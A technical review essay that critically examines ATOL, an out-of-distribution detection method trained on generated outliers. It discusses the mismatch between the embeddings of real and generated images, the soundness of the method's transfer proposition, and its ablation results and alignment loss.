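Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, measured this for text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They embedded the images with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and measured coverage and density. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their immediate neighbourhood, and density reflects how many generated images fall inside such neighbourhoods. Newer models tended towards high density but low coverage, as could happen with a generator that always shows horses from the side in perfect light.

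They then trained classifiers on generated images of 200 ImageNet classes. When the prompts were plain class names, accuracy on real photographs fell with newer generators, even though these follow prompts better. Detailed captions written from real training images could improve accuracy, but they made the generated data even more compact. We should therefore not expect this part of the mismatch to disappear as generated images become more attractive.

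Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ATOL does nothing to encourage diversity, although they find that diversity is closely related to performance. Replacing DCGAN, the simple GAN they use for CIFAR, with BigGAN cut FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 55.52% to 36.72%. BigGAN's images are more realistic as well as more diverse, so diversity may explain only part of the improvement. ATOL's tight clusters of codes also limit diversity within each class with any generator.

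### Traces of generation and processing

Generated images can also differ from photographs in texture and fine detail. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained two kinds of classifiers to locate the difference: some on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture, and others that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Training on generated data was much less of a disadvantage with depth maps. Current generators apparently reproduce the shapes of objects better than their surfaces.

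Research on detecting generated images provides a more direct measurement. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) used a language model to describe real photographs, then gave the descriptions to recent generators, including Imagen 3 and Flux, so that the real and generated images had similar content. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two using CLIP's embeddings, without changing CLIP. If the two sets of embeddings had the same distribution, no classifier could do better than an AUROC of 50%. This one reached 92.1%, so the embeddings clearly differ even though CLIP was never trained to detect generated images.

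People can see some of the difference. The classifier tended to give higher "generated" scores to images with clean framing and clear low-light detail, and lower scores to images with a documentary look or the texture of instant film. A classifier that used only 168 such named photographic qualities still reached 83.4%.

The mismatch also varies between generators. Willi and colleagues tested the same kind of classifier on older images, mostly from GANs, and its mean average precision was 42%, when guessing would give about 50%. The features that distinguish modern diffusion images from photographs may therefore not be the ones that distinguish DCGAN images from photographs. The CLIP result makes a mismatch in ATOL plausible but does not establish its size or direction.

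The method used to resize generated images can affect a detector's performance. In *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) trained CIFAR-100 detectors on resized outliers from a diffusion model. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each new pixel, while bilinear resizing blends several. Switching from nearest-neighbour to bilinear resizing, with everything else unchanged, cut mean FPR95 from 48.8% to 33.5%. This 15.3-point improvement is slightly larger than the 14.9 points they then gained from their new ways of choosing outliers. Alternating randomly between the two resizing methods brought a further 5.8-point improvement.

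Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that OOD detectors rely more on low-level statistics than on what an image shows. Their experiment varied the outliers, so it does not measure the ID feature mismatch. DCGAN also probably needs no resizing, because it can generate images at CIFAR size. Still, the experiment shows how strongly a network can respond to a processing step that does not change an image's content.

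Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar failure earlier, when they used images distorted with noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new OOD inputs. If a network similarly learns the traces shared by all generated images, it will tend to embed those images apart from photographs.

Implausible content seems to matter much less, at least when the object itself is recognisable. In *Does Feasibility Matter?*, Liu, Bader and Kim (2025) edited photographs of pets, aircraft and cars to give them plausible or implausible backgrounds, colours and textures, such as a terrier on an oil rig. They fine-tuned CLIP on the edited images, and the choice between plausible and implausible edits usually changed its accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. For backgrounds, the largest difference was 1.8 points, on aircraft.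 The images began as real photographs, so the finding may not extend to images without a recognisable object.

### Networks trained only on generated images

The combined effect of these differences appears when a network trained on generated images classifies photographs. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) compared several such networks, which they call synthetic clones, with networks trained on real images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average AUROC on three sets of real OOD photographs, both in per cent.

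| Network | Training images | Accuracy | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million real | 80.12 | 86 |
| ResNet50 clone | 1.2 million generated | 42.89 | 70 |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.78 | 84 |
| ViT-B clone | 16 million generated | 50.96 | 74 |
| MOCOv3 | 1.2 million real | 76.66 | 87 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million real | 84.49 | 91 |
| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.46 | 88 |
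| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.27 | 76 |
| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.11 | 72 |

The first four networks learned from labelled images. For the ResNet50 clone, the image generator Stable Diffusion received prompts that combined a class name, a broader category and a type of place, so the labels matched the intended content. The clone was still little more than half as accurate as the real-image network, and much worse at OOD detection. Even thirteen times as many images did not close the gap for the ViT-B clone. Singh and colleagues took the real-image networks from a public library, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

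SynCLR is an apparent counterexample, but its embeddings may still differ between photographs and generated images. It is self-supervised, meaning that it learned from images without class labels, and it matches or beats most of the networks in the table. Singh and colleagues added a linear classifier to it and trained that classifier on real ImageNet photographs, so the classifier only had to work for photographs. SynCLR's embeddings evidently contain enough information to sort photographs into classes. SynCLR also learned from 500 times as many images as MOCOv3.

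The real photographs used to train SynCLR's final classifier may hide part of the gap between models trained on generated images and those trained on real ones. SynCLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with text, had no extra training on photographs. It trails CLIP by 13 points in accuracy, despite a similar number of training images, but by only 4 points in AUROC. However, SynCLIP and SynCLR also differ in other ways.

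These comparisons measure the effects of a mismatch, not the embedding distributions directly. ATOL also differs because its network learns from real and generated images together and stays about 94% accurate on real CIFAR-10 images. A network could be accurate on both kinds of image and still give them different embeddings.

### One class in two clusters

Cross-entropy depends on an embedding only through the logits. Consider a network with two classes and two-dimensional embeddings $(e_1, e_2)$, whose final part computes $z_{\text{horse}} = e_1$ and $z_{\text{truck}} = -e_1$. Suppose that each group of images sits at a single point:

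| Images | Embedding | Logits (horse, truck) | Probability of "horse" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real horses | $(4, 3)$ | $(4, -4)$ | 99.97% | 0.0003 |
| Auxiliary horses | $(4, -3)$ | $(4, -4)$ | 99.97% | 0.0003 |
| Real trucks | $(-4, 3)$ | $(-4, 4)$ | 0.03% | 0.0003 |
| Auxiliary trucks | $(-4, -3)$ | $(-4, 4)$ | 0.03% | 0.0003 |
| Auxiliary OOD | $(0, -3)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 50% | 0 |

The last loss is the divergence from a uniform prediction, and the others are cross-entropy. The network does almost perfectly on both the real classes and the practice task, yet the features of the real and auxiliary horses are six units apart. Every loss would stay the same if both groups were at $(4, 0)$, or if they were 600 units apart along the second axis.

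Nothing in the loss pulls the two groups together either. If $w_k$ is the vector of weights that turns an embedding $e$ into the logit of class $k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the embedding is

$$\nabla_e \big(-\log p_y\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,(w_k - w_y).$$

In the example, $w_{\text{horse}} = (1,0)$ and $w_{\text{truck}} = (-1,0)$, so the gradient has no component along the second axis. Along the first axis, the gradient is about 1,500 times smaller at 99.97% confidence than at 50%, so the loss soon has little effect along that axis too.

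A real network has far more dimensions in which this can happen. The WRN-40-2 in the CIFAR experiments has 128-dimensional embeddings. With ten classes, the differences $w_k - w_y$ span at most nine dimensions, so at any given moment cross-entropy does not directly pull on an embedding in at least 119 dimensions. With 100 classes, at least 29 such dimensions remain. The outlier-exposure loss also acts through the logits, so it does not directly pull along these dimensions either.

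This doesn't prove that a class will split. Real and auxiliary images pass through the same layers, so a change that affects one group usually affects the other, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, may shrink unnecessary differences. But if the two groups start with different embeddings because of their content, variety or texture, ordinary classification training can succeed without removing the difference.

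### The t-SNE evidence from ATOL

Zheng and colleagues looked for such a split in a WRN-40-2 they had trained on CIFAR-10. They plotted embeddings from the layer before the classifier using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and keeps close neighbours together where possible. Without the alignment loss, the auxiliary ID data appeared far from the real ID data, even though the network had learned to separate ID from OOD data in the practice task. With the alignment loss, the auxiliary and real ID data appeared together, apart from the auxiliary OOD data.

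The plots fit the explanation well, but the distances in them are unreliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could have come from data whose clusters are either strongly or barely separated. A slight change in the distances between the original points can also produce a very different plot. The wide gap before alignment could therefore correspond to a small difference between the embeddings. The overlap after alignment doesn't prove that the distributions match either, because t-SNE can also turn data with two obvious clusters into a plot with no visible clusters.

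A measurement in the original 128 dimensions would be more convincing. For example, a linear classifier could be trained to distinguish real ID embeddings from auxiliary ones, as Willi and colleagues did with CLIP, and its AUROC compared before and after alignment. Zheng and colleagues report no such number, and their plots cover only CIFAR-10. A mismatch in ATOL's network is likely because its auxiliary images differ from photographs in many ways, but these plots don't show how large it is.

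## Why the mismatch can stop detection from transferring

The mismatch in ATOL's network, whatever its size, matters only if it stops what the detector learns on the practice task from carrying over to real images. Zheng and colleagues argue that it does, and that without the mismatch the auxiliary outliers are safe to train on. Their argument consists of a definition, two conditions and a proposition with a two-sentence proof. It does not guarantee detection, and their experiments suggest that the mismatch limits transfer but does not always prevent it.

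### The argument for transfer

Zheng and colleagues call an outlier $x$ reliable, with respect to the real ID data and a mapping $\phi'$, if

$$\phi'(x) \notin \operatorname{supp}\,\phi'_\# P_{\text{in}}.$$

If $\phi'$ leaves images unchanged, a reliable outlier is an image outside the support of the real ID images. If $\phi'$ is the network's feature extractor $\phi$, it is an image whose embedding lies outside the support of the real ID embeddings. The proposition uses the feature extractor, which makes sense for training because images with the same embedding always get the same prediction.

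Reliability in this sense depends on how the network embeds an image. Even a generated image that anyone would call a horse is reliable if the network embeds it away from all real horses. But if a generated outlier lies inside the support of the real ID images, any continuous feature extractor maps it inside the support of the real ID embeddings, so no training can make it reliable.

One condition of the proposition is that the auxiliary ID and auxiliary OOD images have disjoint supports. The other is the transfer condition, $\phi_\# P_{\text{in}} \approx \phi_\# \mathcal{G}^{\text{ID}}$, which requires the mismatch to be small. Proposition 1 also assumes that the network has mastered the practice task, so that the loss

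$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}^{\text{ID}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}^{\text{OOD}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))\big]$$

approaches zero. It concludes that the auxiliary OOD data are then reliable with respect to the real ID data.

The first step of the proof is to infer from the low loss that the auxiliary ID and auxiliary OOD embeddings have disjoint supports. Real ID embeddings have nearly the same distribution as auxiliary ID embeddings, so they should not overlap with the auxiliary OOD embeddings either. Zheng and colleagues write "reliable" in the proposition but "almost reliable" in the last line of the proof, and they do not define "almost reliable".

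### What a small practice loss implies

The proof cites a theorem from *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* to infer disjoint embeddings from low loss. That theorem is an impossibility result about overlapping ID and OOD data. It does not cover the embeddings of a network with a low loss, so a direct argument works better.

Suppose an auxiliary horse and an auxiliary outlier have the same embedding, in a network with ten classes and with $\lambda = 1$. If both are equally common, the total loss is lowest when the network gives 55% to "horse" and 5% to each other class. The cross-entropy for the horse is then 0.60 and the divergence for the outlier is 0.45, a total of 1.05. If such collisions were common, the practice loss could not be close to zero.

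A few collisions are still possible because the loss is an average. Suppose each of its two expectations is 0.01. If the label of an auxiliary ID image gets less than 50% probability, the image's cross-entropy is above 0.693, so this can happen for at most 1.4% of auxiliary ID images. If any of the ten classes gets at least 50% probability on an auxiliary OOD image, the divergence is at least 0.368, so this can happen for at most 2.7% of auxiliary OOD images.

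The outlier region, the part of the embedding space where no class reaches 50%, contains at least 97.3% of the auxiliary OOD images and at most 1.4% of the auxiliary ID images. The two groups are therefore almost completely separate, though their supports may still overlap.

### Perfect practice and chance-level detection

A small example shows how the practice task can fail to help. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the detector's score is the first one. In the table, each group of images sits at a single point. The first column of points has a mismatch between auxiliary and real ID data, and the other two columns have none.

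| | Mismatch | Aligned, real OOD stays | Aligned, real OOD moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary ID | $(3, 0)$ | $(3, 2)$ | $(3, 2)$ |
| Auxiliary OOD | $(-3, 0)$ | $(-3, 0)$ | $(-3, 0)$ |
| Real ID | $(0, 2)$ | $(3, 2)$ | $(3, 2)$ |
| Real OOD | $(0, -2)$ | $(0, -2)$ | $(3, -2)$ |
| AUROC, practice task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC, real task | 50% | 100% | 50% |

With the mismatch, the detector solves the practice task perfectly but gives every real image a score of zero. AUROC counts a tied pair as half, so it is 50%. FPR95 is 100%, because any threshold that accepts the real ID images also accepts all the real OOD images. The real groups are four units apart on the second axis, so the embeddings contain the information the detector needs. But success at the practice task depends only on the first axis, so practice doesn't teach the detector to use the second.

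Alignment brings the two ID groups together at $(3, 2)$. Real ID images now score 3, and no auxiliary outlier is near them, consistent with Proposition 1. Detection then depends on where the real OOD images lie. If they stay where they were, they score zero and detection is perfect. But real ID and real OOD images are both photographs and pass through the same layers, so a change that moves one group may also move the other. If it moves both equally along the first axis, AUROC stays at 50%.

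This example omits ATOL's ordinary training on real ID images, which would make the network's predictions on those images confident, so they would not stay at a neutral point. The same failure can occur with that training included. The earlier horse-and-truck network has training losses that are all close to zero. If it embeds photographs of unfamiliar objects at the same points as real horses or trucks, it is exactly as confident about them as about horses and trucks. In that case, the low confidence it learned on some generated images does not carry over to photographs.

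### How close the distributions have to be

The proof's step from "nearly the same distribution" to "outside the support" fails as it stands. Suppose that 99% of real ID embeddings follow the auxiliary ID distribution exactly, and the other 1% are spread over the same places as the auxiliary OOD embeddings. The two ID distributions are then very similar, but every auxiliary outlier lies inside the support of the real ID embeddings. None of these outliers is reliable, because the definition requires a reliable outlier to lie outside that support.

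A weaker statement does hold. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B |P(B) - Q(B)|.$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be this distance between the real and auxiliary ID embeddings, and let $B$ be the outlier region. If no auxiliary ID embeddings lie in $B$, then

$$\phi_\# P_{\text{in}}(B) = \phi_\# P_{\text{in}}(B) - \phi_\# \mathcal{G}^{\text{ID}}(B) \le \varepsilon.$$

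Therefore, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of real ID images falls in the outlier region. If a share $\delta$ of the auxiliary ID images also lies there, the limit becomes $\varepsilon + \delta$. With $\varepsilon = 3\%$ and $\delta = 1.4\%$ from the loss calculation above, the limit is 4.4%. This is a reasonable meaning for "almost reliable", and the strongest that the proof's premises can support.

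FPR95 gives a sense of how small $\varepsilon$ should be. Suppose images in the outlier region get the lowest scores. If 4% of real ID images lie there, the detector can reject the whole region and still accept 95% of ID images. If 6% lie there, the threshold has to drop into the region, and the detector may then accept many of the outliers it was trained to reject, which would raise FPR95.

Such small distances may be hard to reach. When Willi and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to separate photographs from generated images, their linear classifier had an AUROC of 92.1%. An AUROC of $A$ is possible only if the total variation distance is at least $1 - \sqrt{2(1-A)}$, so the distance between their photographs and generated images was at least 60%. This is only weak evidence about ATOL, but a limit of 60% would be of little use.

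Total variation is also a very strict measure. Real embeddings may almost never coincide exactly with auxiliary ones, just as photographs almost never coincide exactly with a GAN's possible outputs. In that case the distance is 100%, even if every real embedding has an auxiliary one right beside it.

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart embeddings are, and it gives a similar limit if the practice task leaves a gap. Suppose every auxiliary ID embedding is at least $m$ units from the outlier region, and the Wasserstein distance between the two ID distributions is $w$. Each real ID embedding inside the region would have to move at least $m$ units to match an auxiliary one, so at most a fraction $w/m$ of the real ID embeddings can be inside it. With a gap of 6 units and an average move of 0.3, the limit is 5%. Zheng and colleagues report neither $m$ nor $w$, so the limit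 for their network is unclear.

### Safe outliers and detected outliers

Even with perfect alignment, Proposition 1 covers only the auxiliary outliers, not real ones. It gives reason to think that training on the auxiliary outliers won't conflict with training on real ID images, but it doesn't establish whether the network will detect other outliers.

ATOL's other training may separate real ID images from auxiliary outliers without alignment. The full objective includes ordinary cross-entropy on real ID images. If this loss and the loss on auxiliary outliers are both small, the network makes confident predictions on the real ID images and uncertain ones on the auxiliary outliers. The argument about shared embeddings then applies directly to these two groups, without relying on the auxiliary ID data, and shows that they are almost completely separate. For example, the auxiliary outliers in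 the horse-and-truck network are perfectly reliable even though real and auxiliary horses are six units apart.

This shortcut requires a low loss on the real ID distribution, including images outside the training set. ATOL's networks classify about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only about 74% of CIFAR-100 test images, so the shortcut is more convincing for CIFAR-10. Still, a lack of reliable outliers is probably not the main harm from the mismatch.

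A more plausible harm is that the network merely separates photographs from generated images, which makes every auxiliary outlier reliable but doesn't help detect unfamiliar photographs. Alignment works against this because, if real and auxiliary ID images have the same distribution of embeddings, you can't tell from an ID image's embedding whether a generator made it. Auxiliary outliers must then differ from real ID images in some other way, such as their content, and unfamiliar photographs may differ in that way too. This is a good reason to try alignment but not a proof that it works, because the network could still embed unfamiliar photographs and unfamiliar generated images quite differently.

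A guarantee would need a further condition on the real outliers. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the total variation distance between the embeddings of real and auxiliary OOD data. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, and each pair contributes between 0 and 1. Replacing the auxiliary ID images with real ones therefore changes it by at most $\varepsilon$, and replacing the auxiliary outliers with real ones changes it by at most $\varepsilon'$:

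$$|\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{practice}}| \le \varepsilon + \varepsilon'.$$

Domain adaptation theory, which studies learning on one distribution for use on another, has bounds of a similar form. If the practice AUROC is 99%, with $\varepsilon$ at 5% and $\varepsilon'$ at 10%, the real AUROC is at least 84%. Alignment reduces only $\varepsilon$. In both aligned columns of the table above, $\varepsilon$ is zero and $\varepsilon'$ is 100%, yet the real AUROC is 100% in one and 50% in the other. So a small $\varepsilon'$ is sufficient for transfer but not necessary. A detector can detect real outliers that don't resemble the auxiliary ones, as long as they score lower than real ID images.

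No practice task could make $\varepsilon'$ small for every kind of outlier. Zheng and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "real OOD data": samples from one particular distribution, or all inputs whose true label is outside the known classes. They use the broader meaning because they have no real outliers to learn from. That meaning covers endless possible OOD distributions, many of which have nothing in common.

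### When real outliers look familiar to the network

Real outliers sometimes have the same embeddings as ID images, even when people could tell them apart at a glance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. The network did not need features that distinguish cats from dogs to classify its training images, and the embeddings of cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A score based on the distance between a test embedding and the training embeddings reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. A score based on logits would have the same difficulty, because the network computes logits from the embeddings.

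Li's group also measured how much of this error any choice of score could remove. They trained a linear classifier on labelled embeddings of both ID and OOD images, which a real detector never has, and tested it on new ones. With the largest network they tried, a DINOv2 model pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's error was still above 5% when separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of images from other classes.

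They conclude that classifier-based detectors are fundamentally misspecified, because having unusual features or an uncertain label is not the same as being OOD. That seems too sweeping for practical detectors, many of which do much better than chance, but it is a fair objection to any claim that good features for one task guarantee detection in general. Some failures also come from errors in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) identifies a benchmark whose "OOD" set included a class from training, and correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

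Training on outliers helps with some of these cases but may not help with other kinds of outliers. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra outlier class containing cups and skyscrapers. The network detected bottles and cans but failed on animals such as hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. They also found the directions in embedding space that best separated ImageNet from one outlier set. Using only those directions improved detection of that set but worsened detection of other sets.

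Safe outliers, those unlikely to be confused with in-distribution data, don't help much if they are too easy. In an experiment on video classifiers in *What Can We Learn from Harry Potter?* (2025), training with Gaussian noise as the outliers brought minimal improvement. Noise is a very safe choice because no real clip looks like it. Varied real videos brought notable gains, and the largest came from a collection of unusual clips, including surreal ones.

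Outliers can also help a detector recognize inputs that look very different from them. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier of house numbers with ordinary web images as outliers, and it became better at detecting emojis and photographed letters of the alphabet. Averaged over their test sets, the false-alarm rate fell from 6.3% to 0.1%. Whether such transfer occurs has to be tested for each pair of datasets.

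ATOL's results vary in the same way. With alignment, its CIFAR-100 detector has an FPR95 of 13.45% on cropped scene photographs from the LSUN collection and 75.30% on scenes from the Places365 collection. Its improvement over plain MaxLogit is 25.4 points on resized LSUN photographs but only about 4 on Places365. The network, the ID data and the auxiliary data are the same in all these tests, so Proposition 1 applies equally to each and cannot explain why one kind of outlier is so much harder to detect than another.

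### Training without the alignment loss

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of the mismatch by training ATOL without its alignment loss, which pulls real and auxiliary ID embeddings of the same class together. The table compares this version with full ATOL and with the same kind of network before any practice task. All three are scored with MaxLogit, and figures are in per cent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
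|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice task | 33.52 | 91.76 | 71.27 | 80.27 |
| Practice task without alignment | 22.29 | 94.08 | 74.20 | 80.56 |
| Practice task with alignment | 14.54 | 97.01 | 55.06 | 87.26 |

Alignment cuts FPR95 by 7.75 points on CIFAR-10 and by 19.14 points on CIFAR-100. These large reductions support the view that the mismatch limits transfer.

But in the first row, the practice task without alignment already reduces FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 11.23 points, which is 59% of full ATOL's improvement. On CIFAR-100 it has no clear benefit, because FPR95 is slightly worse and AUROC slightly better than with no practice task. Zheng and colleagues describe their plot of unaligned embeddings as a sign that skill at the practice task "cannot benefit" real detection, but the plot is for CIFAR-10, where the unaligned network does much better than the one trained without the practice task.

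The practice task may transfer less on CIFAR-10 than the 11-point gain in the table suggests. ATOL also trains the network for ten more epochs on real ID images, which may account for part of the gain. Running those ten epochs without any generated data would show how much they contribute.

The effect of alignment is also hard to attribute to transfer alone. The alignment loss changes the embeddings of real ID images as well as auxiliary ones, so it may directly improve the features for the real classes. When Zheng and colleagues raised its weight from 0.01 to 1, accuracy on real ID images rose from 92.89% to 94.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.67% to 73.99% on CIFAR-100. FPR95 fell steadily, from 22.99% to 14.11% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.07% to 59.89% on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that the alignment loss helps, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a smaller mismatch or better features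 for the real classes. Measuring the mismatch at each weight would help to separate the two.

Chance variation between runs is too small to explain the main effect. Over five trials of full ATOL, FPR95 averaged 13.93% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.79, and 55.34% on CIFAR-100 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The CIFAR-10 figures appear to contain a mistake, though. One trial almost exactly matches the paper's results for a different network, DenseNet-121, and another matches its results for a different generator, StyleGAN. The other three trials have FPR95s of 14.54%, 14.33% and 14.66%, so the real spread between runs may be even smaller.

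FPR95 varies more between experiments than between runs. With the alignment weight at 1, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 59.89% in the test of different weights and 55.06% in the test that removes alignment, probably because other settings differed. The five trials cover only full ATOL, so the spread of the unaligned version is unknown. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 2.93 points higher than the untreated network's, too small a difference to show that training without alignment harms detection there.

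## Aligning the two distributions class by class

Zheng and colleagues adapted ATOL's alignment loss from federated learning, in which many computers train one shared model without exchanging their data. The original method trains networks on labelled noise images and pulls the embeddings of photographs towards those of the noise images.

### Noise images shared between clients

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a group of clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns it, and the server averages the returned models. This basic procedure, called FedAvg, works poorly when the clients hold different kinds of data. If one client's data is mostly horses and another's is mostly trucks, their models drift apart, and the averaged model may perform poorly on both.

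Sharing some photographs would reduce the drift but expose private data. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Homogeneity Learning*, share noise instead. Their server feeds codes from one Gaussian distribution per class to a randomly initialized StyleGAN-v2 image generator, which produces abstract patterns. A pattern is labelled "horse" only because its code came from the horse Gaussian, much as in ATOL. Every client receives the same patterns and trains on them alongside its own photographs.

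Let $P_k$ be the distribution of client $k$'s photographs and $P_v$ that of the patterns, and let $P_k^y$ and $P_v^y$ be the parts of each that belong to class $y$. The client minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_k}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_v}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_y\Big[d\big(\phi_\# P_k^y,\ \phi_\# P_v^y\big)\Big],$$

where $d$ is a distance between distributions and $\beta$ is a weight. The first two terms are ordinary classification losses on photographs and patterns. The last compares the embeddings of real horses with those of horse patterns, does the same for trucks and every other class, and averages the results. If the classes are equally frequent in both sets, matching each class also matches the joint distribution of embeddings and labels, which rules out swapped classes.

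### What the matching guarantees

Tang and colleagues justify this objective with a theorem about margins. The margin of an image is the distance from its embedding to the nearest embedding that the classifier labels differently, and a misclassified image has a margin of zero. The theorem assumes that both distributions have the same label frequencies and are separable, meaning some classifier can classify each of them without error.

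Let $M_{\text{real}}$ and $M_{\text{noise}}$ be the average margins on photographs and patterns, and let $D$ be the Wasserstein distance between their embeddings, averaged over the classes. The main step of the proof is

$$|M_{\text{real}} - M_{\text{noise}}| \le D.$$

Moving an embedding by one unit changes its distance from the boundary by at most one unit. $D$ is the average length of the moves that turn the pattern embeddings of each class into those of real photographs. If the patterns have an average margin of 6 and $D$ is 1, the photographs have an average margin of at least 5. The full bound also subtracts a term for the limited number of training patterns.

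But the average margin can be positive even when the classifier makes many errors. Suppose half of the patterns have a margin of 10 and half a margin of 2. The embeddings of photographs could coincide with the first half and lie just over 2 units from the second half, on the wrong side of the boundary. Then $D$ is about 1 and the photographs' average margin is about 5, as the inequality requires, but the classifier gets half of the photographs wrong. The theorem also covers only images of known classes, so it doesn't bound a detector's errors on outliers.

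### Noise without matching

The experiments let readers separate the effect of the noise from that of the matching. Tang's group split CIFAR-10 very unevenly among ten clients and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network. The table gives percentage accuracy for FedAvg and three variants designed for uneven data.

| Version | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD | FedNova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise images | 79.98 | 83.56 | 83.58 | 81.35 |
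| Noise images in pre-training only | 80.38 | 82.20 | 83.83 | 80.63 |
| Noise images, no matching | 86.50 | 85.66 | 85.70 | 85.74 |
| Matching to random vectors, no noise images | 85.14 | 84.75 | 85.31 | 86.59 |
| Noise images and matching | 87.82 | 87.30 | 84.87 | 87.56 |

With FedAvg, the noise images alone provide 6.5 of the 7.8 accuracy points that the full method gains. Adding the matching slightly lowers accuracy with SCAFFOLD. Matching also helps by itself, since clients that use no noise images and only pull the features of their photographs towards one cluster of random vectors per class do almost as well.

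One explanation from Tang and colleagues is that a client with photographs of only a few classes now has examples of all ten, so its classifier no longer favours those few. ATOL can't gain this benefit because its network trains on all the real data in one place. When Tang's group also trained in one place, the full method raised accuracy from 92.53% to 92.88% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 74.25% to 71.90% on CIFAR-100. They suspect that the network lacks the capacity to learn 100 classes of patterns as well as 100 classes of photographs.

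Their t-SNE plots show a split like ATOL's. Without matching, all clients embedded the patterns of a class in much the same place, but the photographs were arranged only slightly better than under plain FedAvg. Accuracy still rose by 6.5 points. Generated data can therefore help despite a visible gap between its embeddings and those of real data, which agrees with ATOL's improvement on CIFAR-10 without alignment.

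### The contrastive loss in ATOL

In practice, Tang's group replaced the distance $d$ with a supervised contrastive loss, and ATOL uses a loss of the same family. Such a loss makes embeddings of the same class more similar to each other than to embeddings of other classes.

Let $u$ be the embedding of an auxiliary ID image with label $\hat y$. Let $v_a$ be the embedding of the real ID image $a$ in a comparison set $N$, and let $N^{\hat y}$ contain the $n$ images in $N$ with the same label. Similarity is the dot product $s_a = u \cdot v_a$, and the loss is

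$$\ell_{\text{align}} = -\log\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p \in N^{\hat y}} \frac{e^{s_p}}{\sum_{a \in N} e^{s_a}}\right].$$

Suppose an auxiliary horse has a similarity of 2 to one real horse and 0 to two real images of other classes. The loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1 + 1} = -\log 0.787 \approx 0.24.$$

If all three similarities are 0, the fraction is one third and the loss is 1.10. The formula has the form of a cross-entropy, with real images in place of the classifier's weights. The loss is low when comparing the auxiliary image with real images would give it its assigned label.

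Both kinds of embedding move. Write $P_a$ for the share $e^{s_a}/\sum_{b \in N} e^{s_b}$, and $Q_a$ for the corresponding share among the same-class images only, with $Q_a = 0$ for the other classes. The gradients are

$$\nabla_u \ell_{\text{align}} = \sum_{a \in N} (P_a - Q_a)\, v_a, \qquad \nabla_{v_a} \ell_{\text{align}} = (P_a - Q_a)\, u.$$

When all three similarities are 0, $P_a - Q_a$ is $-0.67$ for the real horse and $0.33$ for each of the others. A training step therefore moves the auxiliary horse and the real horse towards each other, and moves the auxiliary horse and the other two real images apart. Once the similarity to the real horse reaches 2, both effects are about a third as strong.

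Tang and colleagues prevent this two-way movement by blocking the gradient through the pattern embeddings, so that the patterns serve as a common reference and each client's photographs don't pull them in different directions. The pattern embeddings can still shift when the network's weights change, but the matching term doesn't move them directly. ATOL's objective doesn't block the gradient, so the loss reshapes the real classes too.

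### Inside or outside the logarithm

With several real horses in the comparison set, the loss has to combine them somehow. ATOL adds up their shares and then takes the logarithm. The alternative takes the logarithm for each real horse separately and then averages:

$$\ell_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p \in N^{\hat y}} \log \frac{e^{s_p}}{\sum_{a \in N} e^{s_a}}.$$

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested both forms of the loss with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The network reached 78.7% accuracy with $\ell_{\text{out}}$ and 67.4% with the form that ATOL uses. They used $\ell_{\text{out}}$ for the rest of the paper.

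The two forms differ in how they treat distant images of the same class. Suppose an auxiliary horse has a similarity of 2 to one real horse, 0 to a second real horse and 0 to a truck. Under $\ell_{\text{out}}$, the second horse attracts it with a coefficient of 0.39. Under ATOL's form the coefficient is 0.013, about 31 times smaller, because the first horse already supplies most of the sum. According to *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022), the condition behind this form is that a single same-class image has to be more similar than every image of another class. Auxiliary horses could meet this condition by clustering near a few typical photographs, without matching most of the variety of real horses.

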